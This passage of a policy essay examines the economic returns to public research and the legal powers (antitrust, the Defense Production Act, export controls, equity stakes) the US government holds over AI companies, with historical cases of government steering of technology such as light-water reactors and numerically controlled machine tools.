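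The space race had a more disappointing result. Shawn Kantor and Alexander Whalley studied whether NASA's contracts made American manufacturing grow. To avoid just measuring NASA's preference for successful companies, they took their list of space technologies from declassified CIA reports on the Soviet programme. They then used American patents from before 1958 to identify which industries in each county already worked on those technologies, and tracked those local industries from 1947 to 1992.

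In an interview for the American Economic Association's *Technological spillovers* (2025), Kantor said that the favoured industries grew by 35% to 50% relative to others. The benefits did not spread to other industries in the same county or to neighbouring counties, and the favoured companies got bigger without becoming more productive. Each dollar of spending added only about 30 cents of output.

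That last figure is uncertain. An early version of the study, Kantor and Whalley's *Moonshot* (2023), put it at $1.60, about the same as for ordinary government spending. The published version, *Moonshot* (2025), calls the economic effects only modest. Both versions looked at manufacturing. According to the first, this leaves out NASA's spending at universities and its own research centres, where more of the basic science took place. The finding of no productivity gain is more secure than the exact return because it appears in both versions.

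One likely reason wartime research apparently did more is that the work was different. The radar researchers were opening up microwave electronics, whereas Kantor describes the Moon landing as a feat of engineering that combined existing ideas and sped up their development. The two studies also used different measures. Patents can rise without any rise in productivity, so part of the contrast might disappear if both studies had measured the same thing.

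Results from a single programme may not hold for public research in general, as Clancy points out in *Government Funding for R&D and Productivity Growth*. Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023), in *The Returns to Government R&D*, instead looked at the whole US economy from 1948 to 2021. They reviewed every major change in the research budgets of five federal agencies and tried to isolate the changes unrelated to the state of the economy. Then they tracked business productivity over the following years.

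More money for non-defence research led to higher productivity, but the effect became clear only after about eight years. Their estimates imply an annual return of 140% to 210%. A rough version of the calculation shows where such a high number comes from. They estimate that a 1% increase in the country's accumulated non-defence public research raises business output by about 0.06%. The value of that research has averaged only 3.9% of GDP, so:

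return ≈ 0.06 ÷ 0.039 ≈ 1.5, or about 150% a year

The stock of research is small relative to the economy it supports, so even a slight effect on the whole economy is large compared with what the research costs. Fieldhouse and Mertens conclude that non-defence public research accounts for at least a fifth of the growth in business productivity since the Second World War.

Dyèvre (2024), in *Public R&D Spillovers and Productivity Growth*, reached a similar conclusion from 70 years of data on individual American firms. One of Dyèvre's methods uses the chance assignment of patent applications to examiners, some of whom approve applications more readily than others. A 1% fall in the public research that reaches a firm from outside lowers its productivity growth by 0.03% to 0.08%.

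Fieldhouse and Mertens found that defence research had no clear effect on productivity within 15 years. This finding and Ruttan's claim can both be true, because Fieldhouse and Mertens measured research budgets, while Ruttan stressed purchases. Military research is also often secret, and much of it improves particular products. Its benefits may take more than 15 years to appear. By Ruttan's account, ARPA's network took about 25 years to realise its potential. Averages can also hide rare successes, and one success as large as the internet could justify many projects that achieved little.

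It is harder to explain why Kantor and Whalley found low returns to NASA's spending when NASA received most of the increases in non-defence money behind the 140% to 210% estimate. Perhaps the gains came from NASA's laboratories and university grants, or reached companies far from its contractors. Until someone reconciles the two results, it is safer to believe that public research has paid off well on average than to trust any particular rate of return.

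### The government's weight in AI

After early funding from the Pentagon, private companies paid for most of the expensive work on frontier AI. This proved wrong a 2006 forecast by Ruttan, who did not expect private investors to produce the next general-purpose technology. Ruttan wrote that companies can rarely wait even ten years for a return on an investment, so without more public support the following half-century would bring mostly incremental inventions.

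Ruttan acknowledged in 2008 that there could be exceptions. Bell Laboratories could plan decades ahead because AT&T faced little competition and had friendly regulators. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta are in a somewhat similar position, with large profits from established businesses to spend on AI. They can pay for the costly early units, as the military did in Ruttan's cases.

Government is a far less important customer for AI than it was for early semiconductors. In 1960 defence took almost 80% of semiconductor sales. OpenAI entered 2026 with revenue running at more than $20 billion a year, so the government would have had to spend at least $16 billion a year to account for a comparable share of that one company's sales. OpenAI's Pentagon contract is worth at most $200 million, about 1% of one year's revenue. Ruttan's lecture gives no source for the 80% figure, but the contrast would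 still be clear if the true share had been half that.

The gap in investment is larger still. At the start of 2026, Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Meta and Microsoft planned to invest more than $600 billion between them that year, mostly in data centres and chips for AI. The Pentagon's 2026 budget request included $13.4 billion for autonomous systems, most of it for drones and other uncrewed vehicles. In 1953, the Army paid for half of Bell's transistor work. To pay for the same share of this investment, the government would need to add another $600 billion a year to what the companies spend.

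The federal budget of $6.4 trillion that 80,000 Hours cites is more than ten times as large, but Congress decides only about a quarter of it each year, or some $1.7 trillion, and around half of that is for defence. About three-fifths of federal spending goes on programmes such as Social Security and Medicare, which pay out automatically under existing law, and roughly an eighth goes on interest. All non-defence research came to 1.5% of the budget in 2020, according to Kantor and Whalley, which would be about $96 billion of a $6.4 trillion budget.

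| If the US government gave AI... | Annual cost | Compared with the four companies' 2026 plans |
|---|---|---|
| all its non-defence research money | about $96 billion | about a sixth |
| the budget share NASA had at its 1966 peak (4.4%) | about $280 billion | less than half |
| an equal match for the four companies | $600 billion | the same |
| everything Congress decides each year | about $1.7 trillion | nearly three times as much |

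The options in the first and last rows are impossible in practice, because they would mean closing down other research or the rest of the government. The second has a precedent in NASA, whose budget grew about sevenfold after inflation between 1961 and 1966, once the president and Congress agreed that they had to beat the Soviet Union. A similar panic about AI could produce a similar increase, and the government could borrow to pay for it. Even then, it would spend less than half of what four companies had already planned to spend for their own reasons.

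These comparisons are rough. The companies spend some of their money on warehouses and ordinary computing, and building a data centre is not the same as doing research. Secret military programmes may add to the government's total. But no plausible correction would bring the government close to its position in semiconductors in 1960.

### What public money can still decide

A small share of total spending can matter a great deal if it pays for things nobody else will fund. The wartime research contracts cost about $9 billion in 2022 prices, an amount the four companies would now invest in less than a week, but their effects were still visible decades later. It is therefore useful to ask what companies are not funding.

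Companies leave much of the basic science to government. According to Fieldhouse and Mertens, American businesses have spent about seven times as much on developing products as on basic research since the Second World War. Over the same period, the government spent less than business on development but more on basic research. An AI company has more reason to improve the methods it already sells than to spend ten years on an approach that might fail. A grant of a few million dollars can keep work on such an approach going. But Fieldhouse and Mertens also find that research can take eight years or more to pay off. If advanced AI arrives within a few years, such research may come too late to shape it.

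Public money can also determine whether anyone builds AI for unprofitable uses, such as developing treatments for diseases of the poor or providing tools to courts and schools that cannot afford commercial prices. Because a capable model already exists, the government needs to pay only for adapting it and putting it to use, which costs far less than training one.

In security, the government is often the only buyer, so it can have whatever it is willing to pay for. But an industry that depends on one customer is fragile. Seymour Cray's machines were most of the high-end computers used by American defence agencies until the Cold War ended, when Cray could not find a buyer for the newest one. A special military version of AI could also lose its only buyer, and it could fall behind commercial models, which have many more customers to pay for their improvement.

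The government would have much more influence over AI if private investors lost confidence. When aircraft orders collapsed after the First World War, a few public customers were enough to keep the industry going. In an AI crash, modest federal purchases could determine which companies survived and who got the chips and staff of those that failed. An official who wants influence over AI might therefore do better to keep money in reserve for a crash than to add a few per cent to total investment during a boom.

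Federal money can no longer determine whether companies build frontier AI, and it can't do much to change the pace while private investment stays this high. Extra subsidies might mostly raise the price of chips and electricity. Withholding money would have even less effect, since a company that gets 1% of its revenue from the Pentagon can afford to lose it. A government will need to use the law to get such a company to do something it doesn't want to do.

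## Legal powers that only a government has

The evidence from AI supports premise 3, that a government's legal powers make a difference, better than it supports premise 2. In June 2026 the US government got Anthropic to take two of its best models offline and OpenAI to hold back a new one, and it did not have to pay either company. But these were powers to stop a company from selling something, and American law gives the government far fewer ways to make a company build something different.

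A binding power, such as an export control, carries penalties for disobedience. A request doesn't, but a company may still agree to one if it expects the government to order it to comply after a refusal. This probably explains OpenAI's delay.

### Antitrust and the Bell System

Under the Sherman Act of 1890, the Justice Department can sue a company that gains or protects a monopoly by unfair means. It cannot act against a company just for being big, and nothing changes until a court rules or the company settles. A settlement approved by a judge, called a consent decree, binds the company as a judgment would.

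The 1956 decree against the Bell System shows how a government can use antitrust law to shape a general-purpose technology. The Bell System, made up of AT&T and its subsidiaries, controlled 98% of American long-distance telephone facilities. Its telephone companies bought all their equipment from Western Electric, an AT&T subsidiary that made more than 90% of the country's telecommunications equipment. In January 1949 the Justice Department sued to separate Western Electric from AT&T and split it into three competing companies.

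The Defense Department, which relied on Bell Laboratories for military research, lobbied to keep the company whole, and the Justice Department settled for much less than a breakup. Bell had to license its 7,820 existing patents for free to almost anyone who asked and stay out of every business except telecommunications. Bell had proposed compulsory licensing in 1954, though with royalties. A congressional subcommittee later called the settlement "devoid of merit" as a way of enforcing antitrust law.

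*How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) estimated the free patents' effect on innovation by counting how often other companies' later patents cited them. Inventors had to cite any Bell patent they built on, even when the licence was free, so citations are a rough measure of follow-on invention. The study compared 4,533 Bell patents from before the lawsuit with 70,180 other patents of the same age and technology class and with the same number of earlier citations.

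Until 1954, other companies cited the two groups at almost the same rate. Citations to Bell's patents pulled ahead in 1955, when companies could already see the settlement coming, and the gap closed in 1960, around the time the average patent expired. Without the decree, a Bell patent would have received about 0.115 citations a year from other companies between 1955 and 1960. It received 0.020 more than that:

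0.020 ÷ 0.115 ≈ 0.17, or a rise of 17%

About 70% of the rise in citations to Bell's patents came from individual inventors and young, small companies. Their citations went up by 32%, against 6% for everyone else. Bell had preferred to swap licences with other patent holders, but new companies had little to swap. Four large companies, including General Electric and RCA, already had access to Bell's patents before the decree, and they did not cite Bell more often after it. Growing interest in Bell's fields is therefore unlikely to explain the rise.

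The decree had little effect in telephone equipment, the industry the lawsuit was about. Competitors could now use Bell's patents to make telephones, but Bell's operating companies refused to connect telephones not made by Western Electric. The industry opened to competition only after a second lawsuit led to the breakup of the Bell System in 1984. Watzinger and Schnitzer found that American patenting in telecommunications then rose by 19%, and that companies unrelated to Bell accounted for the increase.

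Watzinger and colleagues also estimate that narrow technical fields with at least one Bell patent had about 25% more patent applications than they would have had without the decree, and that the gap kept growing after the patents expired. This estimate is less reliable than the 17% because Bell's fields already had much more patenting than the comparison fields, and the rise began in 1953, before the terms of the decree were known. But *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (2020), the published version of the study, still finds a lasting increase outside telecommunications.

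The transistor shows that a lawsuit can change a company's behaviour before it ends. Bell's managers did not want to draw attention to their market power, so in 1952 they began to license the transistor to everyone on the same terms. Forty companies sent people to a nine-day course, and 30 companies then paid $25,000 each for a licence. Citations to Bell's transistor-related patents rose by about 52% from 1953. Watzinger and colleagues warn readers to treat this estimate with caution, because few other inventions are comparable to the transistor. The Army was also paying to spread the technology, so the lawsuit accounts for only part of the rise. Citations did not jump again when the licences became free in 1956, which suggests that access mattered more than price.

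A decree like Bell's would probably do less for AI, because a new AI company needs chips, data, skilled staff and the weights of a capable model more than it needs access to patents. A court could order a dominant developer to license its weights, but the government would first have to prove that the developer broke the law, which takes years. The Justice Department sued Google over its search monopoly in October 2020, two years before ChatGPT existed, and the judge did not decide on remedies until September 2025. He banned exclusive deals to distribute Google's search engine and its Gemini app, which may affect who uses Google's AI but not how Google builds it.

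### Contracts and the Defense Production Act

A government can attach conditions to anything it buys, such as a security standard or a minimum amount of testing. It needs only a budget and a willing seller. But a seller that dislikes the conditions can refuse the contract, and a frontier AI company can afford to lose the revenue.

Early in 2026, the Pentagon demanded that AI suppliers allow any lawful use of their models. Anthropic refused to drop two limits, on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to cancel its contract, to label the company a supply-chain risk, and to compel it to comply under the Defense Production Act. The second threat, which treated Anthropic as too dangerous to use, was hard to reconcile with the third, which treated it as essential.

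Anthropic did not give in. On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its models, and the Pentagon went ahead with the label, which keeps a company's products out of military contracts. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon the same day. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a second version of the label, issued under a different law. Anthropic was still fighting the government in court in June, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6 as US seeks early access*.

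The dispute changed whom Anthropic served, but the Pentagon's buying power could not make the company give up its two limits. The Pentagon could still switch to another supplier.

The Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 at the start of the Korean War, gives the government more power because a company cannot simply decline its orders. The president can require companies to accept defence orders and fill them before anyone else's, the power Bowerman had in mind in the 80,000 Hours guide. The Pentagon does this routinely for ordinary military supplies, and it could do the same to get chips or computing power for AI ahead of other customers. The act also lets the president ration scarce materials and help pay for new factories. Congress has to renew most of these powers every few years.

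Another part of the act lets the government demand information from industry. The Biden administration used it as the legal basis for Executive Order 14110, the order on sharing safety tests. Critics said this stretched a law about military supply too far, but Trump revoked the order in January 2025 before any court settled the question.

The act is weaker when the government wants a new product. Under the rules for priority orders, a company may reject an order for a product it does not normally supply. Anthropic could have argued that a model for unrestricted military use was such a product. Hegseth did not carry out that threat, so nobody knows whether the argument would have worked. When Trump used the act in March 2020 to make General Motors build ventilators, the company was already preparing to build them.

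Presidents also can't compel companies without some basis in law. In 1952 Harry Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do so, and he had to return the mills.

### Export controls

Export controls are the strongest legal power that the US government has used on AI. Under a 2018 law, the Commerce Department can forbid a company to sell a product abroad without a licence. It can impose this requirement on a single company by letter, with immediate effect, and Congress exempted most of its decisions from the usual court review. The controls' main limit is that they do not cover sales to Americans. They also work badly when foreign suppliers can provide a substitute, as happened with encryption in the 1990s.

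The controls on advanced chips changed what Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, built for China. After the first rules in October 2022, Nvidia designed the A800 for that market, with slower connections between chips to stay under the legal limit. When the Commerce Department tightened the rules a year later, Nvidia designed the H20, which had much less computing power than the best chips it continued to develop for other markets.

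In April 2025 the US government required a licence for the H20 too, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge, largely for stock it could no longer sell. The government reversed this decision in July. In August Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from certain chip sales to China in return for licences. The deal had little effect on who bought Nvidia's chips, because the Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying the H20 and few did. In December Trump announced that Nvidia could sell a more powerful chip, the H200, to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25%.

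These deals may not have been legal. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the 2018 law bars the government from charging a fee for an export licence application. But by threatening to refuse a licence, the government could ask for money it probably had no right to demand. A company that wants the licence has little reason to sue, and anyone else would struggle to convince a court that the deal had harmed them.

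In early June 2026 the Commerce Department, citing national security, used export controls to order Anthropic to cut off foreign access to two of its top models. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic disputed the order but took the models offline. Anthropic probably took them offline for everyone because the order applied to foreign nationals, and an online service cannot easily check every user's citizenship. If so, the export control also caused Americans to lose access.

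The Commerce Department had abandoned its general rule on exporting model weights a year earlier, so a developer can't tell from the published rules alone what the government might forbid.

### Review before release

No federal law lets an agency keep an AI model off the market until it passes a test. The Food and Drug Administration can do this with medicines because Congress gave it the power in 1938, after an untested drug killed about a hundred people. Trump chose a voluntary system for AI models.

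Trump set up this system in an executive order on 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order gave agencies 60 days to develop secret tests of how well AI models can hack computers. The director of the NSA uses the results to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, which the government helps choose. An earlier version had a 90-day review, but Trump dropped it after technology executives lobbied him, according to *Trump's AI push turns government into reviewer, warfighter supplier and possible shareholder* (Buntz, 2026).

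The order does not authorise a compulsory licence or clearance for new models, but it leaves agencies' existing legal powers intact, including the Commerce Department's power over exports. A developer that declined a voluntary review could still receive the kind of order Anthropic received that month.

OpenAI faced this situation within weeks, when it was ready to release GPT-5.6. Two White House offices asked it to stagger the release, and on 26 June it gave access to a small group of partners instead of the public. Quartz (2026) reported that there were 20 partners and that the government was approving access "customer by customer". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, hoped to release the model to the public a couple of weeks later, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

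Although OpenAI described the arrangement as voluntary, Tom's Hardware reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had warned Altman in a call not to release GPT-5.6 without approval from government agencies. Lutnick's department had just forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, so Altman had good reason to take the warning seriously. In practice, the arrangement was close to compulsory clearance, which the executive order did not authorise.

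OpenAI may have had other reasons to agree. Altman said that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea", and the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, which is a bad time to fight the government. But he objected to the government picking OpenAI's customers, and the company said that this level of oversight should not become permanent. OpenAI probably would not have chosen the same arrangement if the government had no power to punish a refusal. The request affected the release date and who could use the model at first, but there is no sign that it changed the model itself.

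The effect of the voluntary framework is harder to judge. A White House official confirmed on 3 August that the administration had finished it but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. As of the next day, the White House had not published the document or the tests, or announced when companies would start using them, according to Wang (2026), *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*. Without that information, outsiders cannot tell whether a company has changed a release because of the framework.

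On 29 September Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a separate accord on safety. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists four layers of control that each company should have:

- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
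- an outside auditor or evaluator that assesses them
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it includes no penalties and leaves open who chooses the auditors and what standards they apply, as NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) pointed out. Several of the companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, had already promised to use independent evaluators, according to Eastland's *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*. The accord may have added little to what those companies would have done anyway.

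Officials met the companies on 3 December to set deadlines for the accord. According to CNA (2026), the companies agreed that by 31 December 2026 they would form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum standards for those controls, and will "aim to" have the board committee meet. None of these deadlines has passed, so the accord has not yet been properly tested.

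The accord could gain legal force in two ways. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the accord's text raises the possibility of turning its steps into law. The Federal Trade Commission can also act against companies that deceive their customers, and it has often treated broken privacy promises as deception. It could try the same with a company that falsely claimed to have an outside auditor, though a promise to "aim to" do something is hard to break.

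### Public shares in AI companies

A government that owns shares in a company can vote on some of its decisions and receive part of its profits. It can buy the shares, accept them in return for something else, or take them as a tax if Congress passes a law. Its influence depends mostly on how many votes it has, since the other shareholders can outvote an owner with 5%.

The US government acquired about 10% of the chipmaker Intel in August 2025 for $8.9 billion. The money came from grants that Intel had won but not yet received, so the government got shares for money it had planned to give away. Two weeks before the deal, Trump had publicly demanded that Intel's chief executive resign over his business ties to China. Intel agreed to the deal but could not comfortably have refused it.

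The government took no seat on Intel's board and agreed to vote with the board in most cases. It can buy another 5% of the company cheaply if Intel gives up majority control of its chip factories, which makes Intel somewhat less likely to sell them. Apart from that, the stake had no obvious effect on what Intel built or whom it served.

On 5 June 2026 Trump suggested doing something similar with AI companies, telling reporters, "You make them a partnership in this revolution" (Lichtenberg 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). Officials had reportedly already held preliminary talks with AI companies about buying shares. In July Altman was reported to be floating the idea that leading AI companies give 5% of their shares to US public funds (Moon 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*).

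Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a much larger transfer in his American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, which would impose a one-time tax of 50%, paid in stock, on the largest AI companies. If that stock carried ordinary votes, the government could become the largest shareholder in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. It would then have a say in what they built, which a 5% stake would not give it. Congress has not passed the bill, and the companies would almost certainly challenge such a tax in court.

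Public ownership would give the government more influence over AI companies, but it could also drive away foreign customers and so reduce the companies' influence in the world. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, wrote on LinkedIn that nobody would trust an American AI company that the US government partly owned, and compared this to American distrust of the Chinese company Huawei.

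By early December, none of the reported talks had given a government shares in an AI company. According to The National, Anthropic announced in October that it would commit 5% of its shares to a public benefit fund, and more if the company grows. But the fund would belong to Anthropic, and shareholders still had to approve it. Both the talk of public stakes and the wider public backlash against AI may have encouraged the company to plan the fund.

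### What the companies changed

| US action | Legal force | What the companies changed |
|---|---|---|
| Chip export controls, from 2022 | Binding | Nvidia built weaker chips for China and lost customers there |
| Revenue-share deal, August 2025 | Agreement, backed by export controls | Nvidia could sell the H20 to China again, but sold few |
| Intel stake, August 2025 | Agreement, under political pressure | Little visible change |
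| Measures against Anthropic, from February 2026 | Binding, partly blocked in court | Anthropic lost government customers and kept its limits |
| Export order to Anthropic, June 2026 | Binding | Anthropic took two models offline |
| GPT-5.6 request, June 2026 | Request, probably backed by export controls | OpenAI delayed general release and served 20 partners first |
| Testing framework, August 2026 | Voluntary | Unknown |
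| Safety accord, September 2026 | Voluntary | Too early to tell |
| Public stakes and the Sanders bill, 2026 | Proposals | No shares transferred |

Export controls account for nearly all the clear changes. They work quickly and need no new law, and a company has little chance of defeating them in court. Congress designed them for sales abroad, but they also gave the government some control over releases at home. They give the government a lot of power over companies that barely need its money, so premise 3 does not depend on Congress passing an AI law.

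But the changes mostly affected when a company released a product and who could buy it. The only clear case in which a company built something different is Nvidia's weaker chips for China, which it made in addition to its normal products. No frontier developer is known to have trained a different model because of a federal order. A law that set conditions on training could have that effect, and so could a government that held enough shares to choose a company's directors. The law would need Congress, and so would getting that many shares, unless the company agreed to sell them.

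## Changing a technology's direction as well as its speed

Governments have sometimes decided which version of a technology people build (the first half of premise 4). The US Navy's choice of a submarine reactor largely settled what kind of nuclear power station Americans would build, and the US Air Force shaped the design of automatic machine tools. In both cases officials were buying for military needs and gave little thought to civilian users. Governments have so far had much less effect on the design of AI, and none has seriously tried the most ambitious proposal, steering AI towards helping workers instead of replacing them.

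### A test for steering

It is easy to mistake acceleration for steering. If a government pays for a design that was going to win anyway, the design only wins sooner. A case of steering should meet four conditions:

1. At least two workable versions of the technology existed.
2. The government favoured one of them.
3. That version won.
4. It would probably not have won without the government.

The fourth condition is the hardest to establish. Useful evidence includes what people built in countries whose governments favoured a different version of the technology, and what buyers chose when the government wasn't paying.

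Reactors, machine tools and airships are cases where someone has already argued that a government changed the outcome, so they can show that governments can steer a technology, but not how often they do.

### The light-water reactor

A nuclear reactor needs a coolant to carry away heat, and most reactors also need a moderator, a material that slows neutrons so the chain reaction continues. A light-water reactor uses ordinary water for both. Other designs use heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen, or combine a gas coolant with a graphite moderator.

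Light-water reactors are compact, so they suit submarines, and in 1950 the Navy decided to develop one for its first nuclear submarine. When President Eisenhower wanted civilian nuclear power quickly, the Navy's reactor chief, Hyman Rickover, had a design ready. According to Physics Today's *Why did the US abandon a lead in reactor design?*, Rickover's team adapted a ship's reactor for a power station at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, and the station was running less than four years after construction began.

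The economist Robin Cowan argued in *Nuclear Power Reactors* (1990) that this head start explains why light water came to dominate the world market even though many engineers considered other designs better. By the time those designs were ready, light water was too well established to displace. Rival designs did exist. Ruttan counted seven American prototype power stations in 1962, with various coolants and moderators, but the experiments were over by the mid-1960s.

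Light water may also have won on merit. *Innovation Pathway Study* (Gillespie, Johnson and colleagues, 2016), a history written for the US Department of Energy, reports that it was the most economical and reliable design in the experiments and demonstration plants of the Atomic Energy Commission, the agency in charge of nuclear power. The Commission concentrated on light water after several other designs failed in the second round of demonstrations. But the Navy had already spent years developing light water, and this head start may partly explain its good results.

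Market competition never properly tested the designs either. Gillespie and colleagues point out that the Commission had narrowed the field before commercial competition began. General Electric and Westinghouse then sold their first full-scale plants at fixed prices and lost heavily. The low prices misled other buyers about the cost, and by the time the first full-scale plants were running, American utilities had ordered 70 gigawatts of nuclear capacity.

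Britain and Canada provide better evidence on the fourth condition. The British government backed gas-cooled reactors, the Canadian government backed heavy-water ones, and each country built the kind its government backed. Both kinds produced electricity for decades. Britain later chose a light-water reactor for Sizewell B, which opened in 1995, but by then other countries had been improving the design for decades.

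The light-water reactor therefore passes the test. It would have been a serious contender even without the Navy, because the United States already had plants from its bomb programme that could enrich the uranium it needs. But it would probably not have had the American market to itself by the mid-1960s. Nobody knows whether a better reactor lost out, but that is a separate question.

### Numerically controlled machine tools

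A machine tool, such as a lathe or a milling machine, cuts metal into parts. After the Second World War, engineers wanted to automate these machines without losing their ability to make many different parts in small batches. By 1947 General Electric, the toolmaker Gisholt and a few smaller firms had a method called record-playback. A skilled machinist made the first part while a magnetic tape recorded the machine's movements, and playing back the tape produced identical copies. The alternative was *numerical control*, in which a programmer calculated the cutting path from a drawing and encoded it on tape.

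The historian David Noble's *Social choice in machine design* (1979) traces how numerical control won. John Parsons, a Michigan manufacturer of helicopter rotor blades, sold the idea to the Air Force in 1949, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) did most of the research. Until 1953 only one toolmaker invested its own money in the technology. In 1955, when the only complete machine was in MIT's laboratory, the Air Force changed its budget for stockpiling machine tools to specify numerical control. It committed to buying, installing and maintaining more than 100 machines in its contractors' factories. The military spent at least $62 million on the technology between 1949 and 1959.

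This looks like steering, but Noble concedes that record-playback could not make the complicated aircraft parts the Air Force needed, which required movement along four or five axes. Numerical control was the only workable method for those parts. For simpler parts, he argues, record-playback was just as accurate and would have suited small workshops because it needed no computer or mathematicians.

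Noble argues that record-playback failed mainly because managers wanted to take control of production away from machinists. At a demonstration of General Electric's system, one visitor asked for "something that will do what we say, not what we do". If Noble is right, there is less reason to think the government changed the technology's direction, because managers who wanted that much control might have chosen numerical control without the Air Force once computers became cheap enough.

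Most academic reviewers praised Noble's book on the subject, *Forces of Production* (1984), according to *David F. Noble* (2011), an obituary in the journal *Technology and Culture*. But the labour historian David Brody called its approach dogmatic and saw a gap between what the military wanted and what industry wanted. Merritt Roe Smith, a historian of technology, admired the research but thought Noble neglected economic explanations.

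B. Kuttner, who ran a machine-tool company in Ann Arbor, objected in a 1984 letter to The New York Review of Books. Kuttner wrote that small workshops used numerical control because it was a practical way to make batches of 50 to 2,000 parts, and that it worked only with an experienced machinist in charge. Kuttner thought such workshops had about 90% of the numerically controlled machines. The journalist James Fallows replied with a 1983 survey showing that plants with more than 100 employees had 60% of them. But those plants also had 60% of all machine tools, so numerically controlled machines made up the same share of machine tools in smaller plants as in larger ones. As prices fell, smaller plants were buying them without Air Force money.

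The Air Force had a clearer effect on how people programmed the machines. It promoted a single language, APT, which could control up to five axes and would make it easier to move work between factories in a war. Many aircraft companies already had simpler languages that worked. Their plants resisted the change, but senior management overruled them because the companies wanted Air Force contracts. APT was unreliable for years and needed large computers and highly skilled programmers. According to Noble, it held back simpler languages for a decade.

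APT meets all four conditions, and the plants' resistance to it is good evidence that they would not have chosen it themselves. Numerical control as a whole meets them only in part. The Air Force brought it into use earlier and made the early American version expensive and complicated, but numerical control would probably have prevailed over record-playback anyway.

That contest may still have mattered a great deal to machinists. *Computerized Machine Tools and the Transformation of US Manufacturing* finds that between 1970 and 2010, the industries most exposed to computerised machine tools raised labour productivity and cut production jobs, although union members were protected from the losses. Nobody knows how many of those jobs record-playback would have saved.

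### Aeroplanes and airships

The weakest case is Brauer's suggestion that military money diverted aviation from airships. In the First World War airships were about as fast as aeroplanes and could carry far more over longer distances.

This case does not meet the second condition, because governments backed airships too. The US Navy had a programme of large rigid airships from 1919 to 1939. *What About the Airship?* (Miller, 2020) recounts that the programme lost four of its five ships and 105 men. The British government paid for two giant airships to connect its empire, and ended the scheme after one, the R101, crashed in France in 1930.

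The fourth condition probably fails as well. In Smithsonian magazine's *The Akron and Macon's Hail Mary Pass*, the curator Tom Crouch calls airships a "transitional technology". They could carry heavy loads over long distances well before aeroplanes could, but aeroplanes proved better for both passengers and war. There is little reason to think military money stopped airships from beating aeroplanes.

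### How a temporary subsidy can change direction

*Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, 2002) explains why companies develop one kind of technology instead of another. The two main forces are the *price effect*, which draws innovation towards things that are scarce and therefore expensive, and the *market-size effect*, which draws it towards things that many people will buy. If past work also makes further work in the same direction more profitable, a small early advantage can grow.

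Suppose a developer can improve one of two AI tools for clinics each year, at the same cost. Tool A replaces clerks and has 1,000 customers, each of which would pay $60 for an improvement. Tool B helps nurses, who are scarcer than clerks, so each customer would pay $80, but it has only 600 customers. An improvement to A brings in $60,000 and an improvement to B brings in $48,000, so the developer works on A.

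Now suppose each improvement also attracts 100 new customers to the tool, and the government offers $15,000 a year for improving B.

| Year | Revenue from improving A | Revenue from improving B | Subsidy for B | Developer improves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $60,000 | $48,000 | $15,000 | B |
| 2 | $60,000 | $56,000 | $15,000 | B |
| 3 | $60,000 | $64,000 | None | B |

After two years of subsidies totaling $30,000, the developer prefers B without a subsidy. If the government had waited until year 3 to start, A would have had 1,200 customers, and improving it would have brought in $72,000. The subsidy would then have had to exceed $24,000 a year at first, twice the minimum needed in year 1.

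The example assumes that customers keep paying $80 as B spreads. If that price fell, the subsidy would have to last longer and might have to be permanent. In *The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (2012), Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues show that a temporary subsidy for clean technology can produce a lasting switch from dirty technology if the two are close substitutes, but not if the economy needs both.

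Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues tested the theory on the car industry in *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change* (2016). They compared patents for electric, hybrid and hydrogen cars ("clean") with patents for combustion engines ("dirty"). Companies faced different fuel prices, including taxes, depending on the countries where they did business. A 10% higher fuel price was associated with about 10% more clean patents and fewer dirty ones. Companies also tended to continue with the kind of technology they had worked on before. In the study's simulation, fuel prices had to rise by about 40% for clean technology to overtake dirty technology within 15 years.

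The study supports both parts of the theory, that prices can redirect inventors and that their past work holds them back. It also shows that the change can be slow and expensive. A fuel tax has an advantage that an AI policy would lack, because the fuel a car burns is much easier to measure than how far an AI tool helps workers or replaces them.

### Proposals to steer AI towards workers

In *Steering Technological Progress*, Korinek and Stiglitz identify three factors that determine how good an innovation is for workers: how well it complements their labour, how poor the affected workers are, and how large a share of the product's cost goes to wages. A tool that makes low-paid care workers more valuable would do well on all three. They also find that as technology reduces the value of labour, steering at first does more good, but beyond a certain point it does less, and governments should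 rely more on redistributing income.

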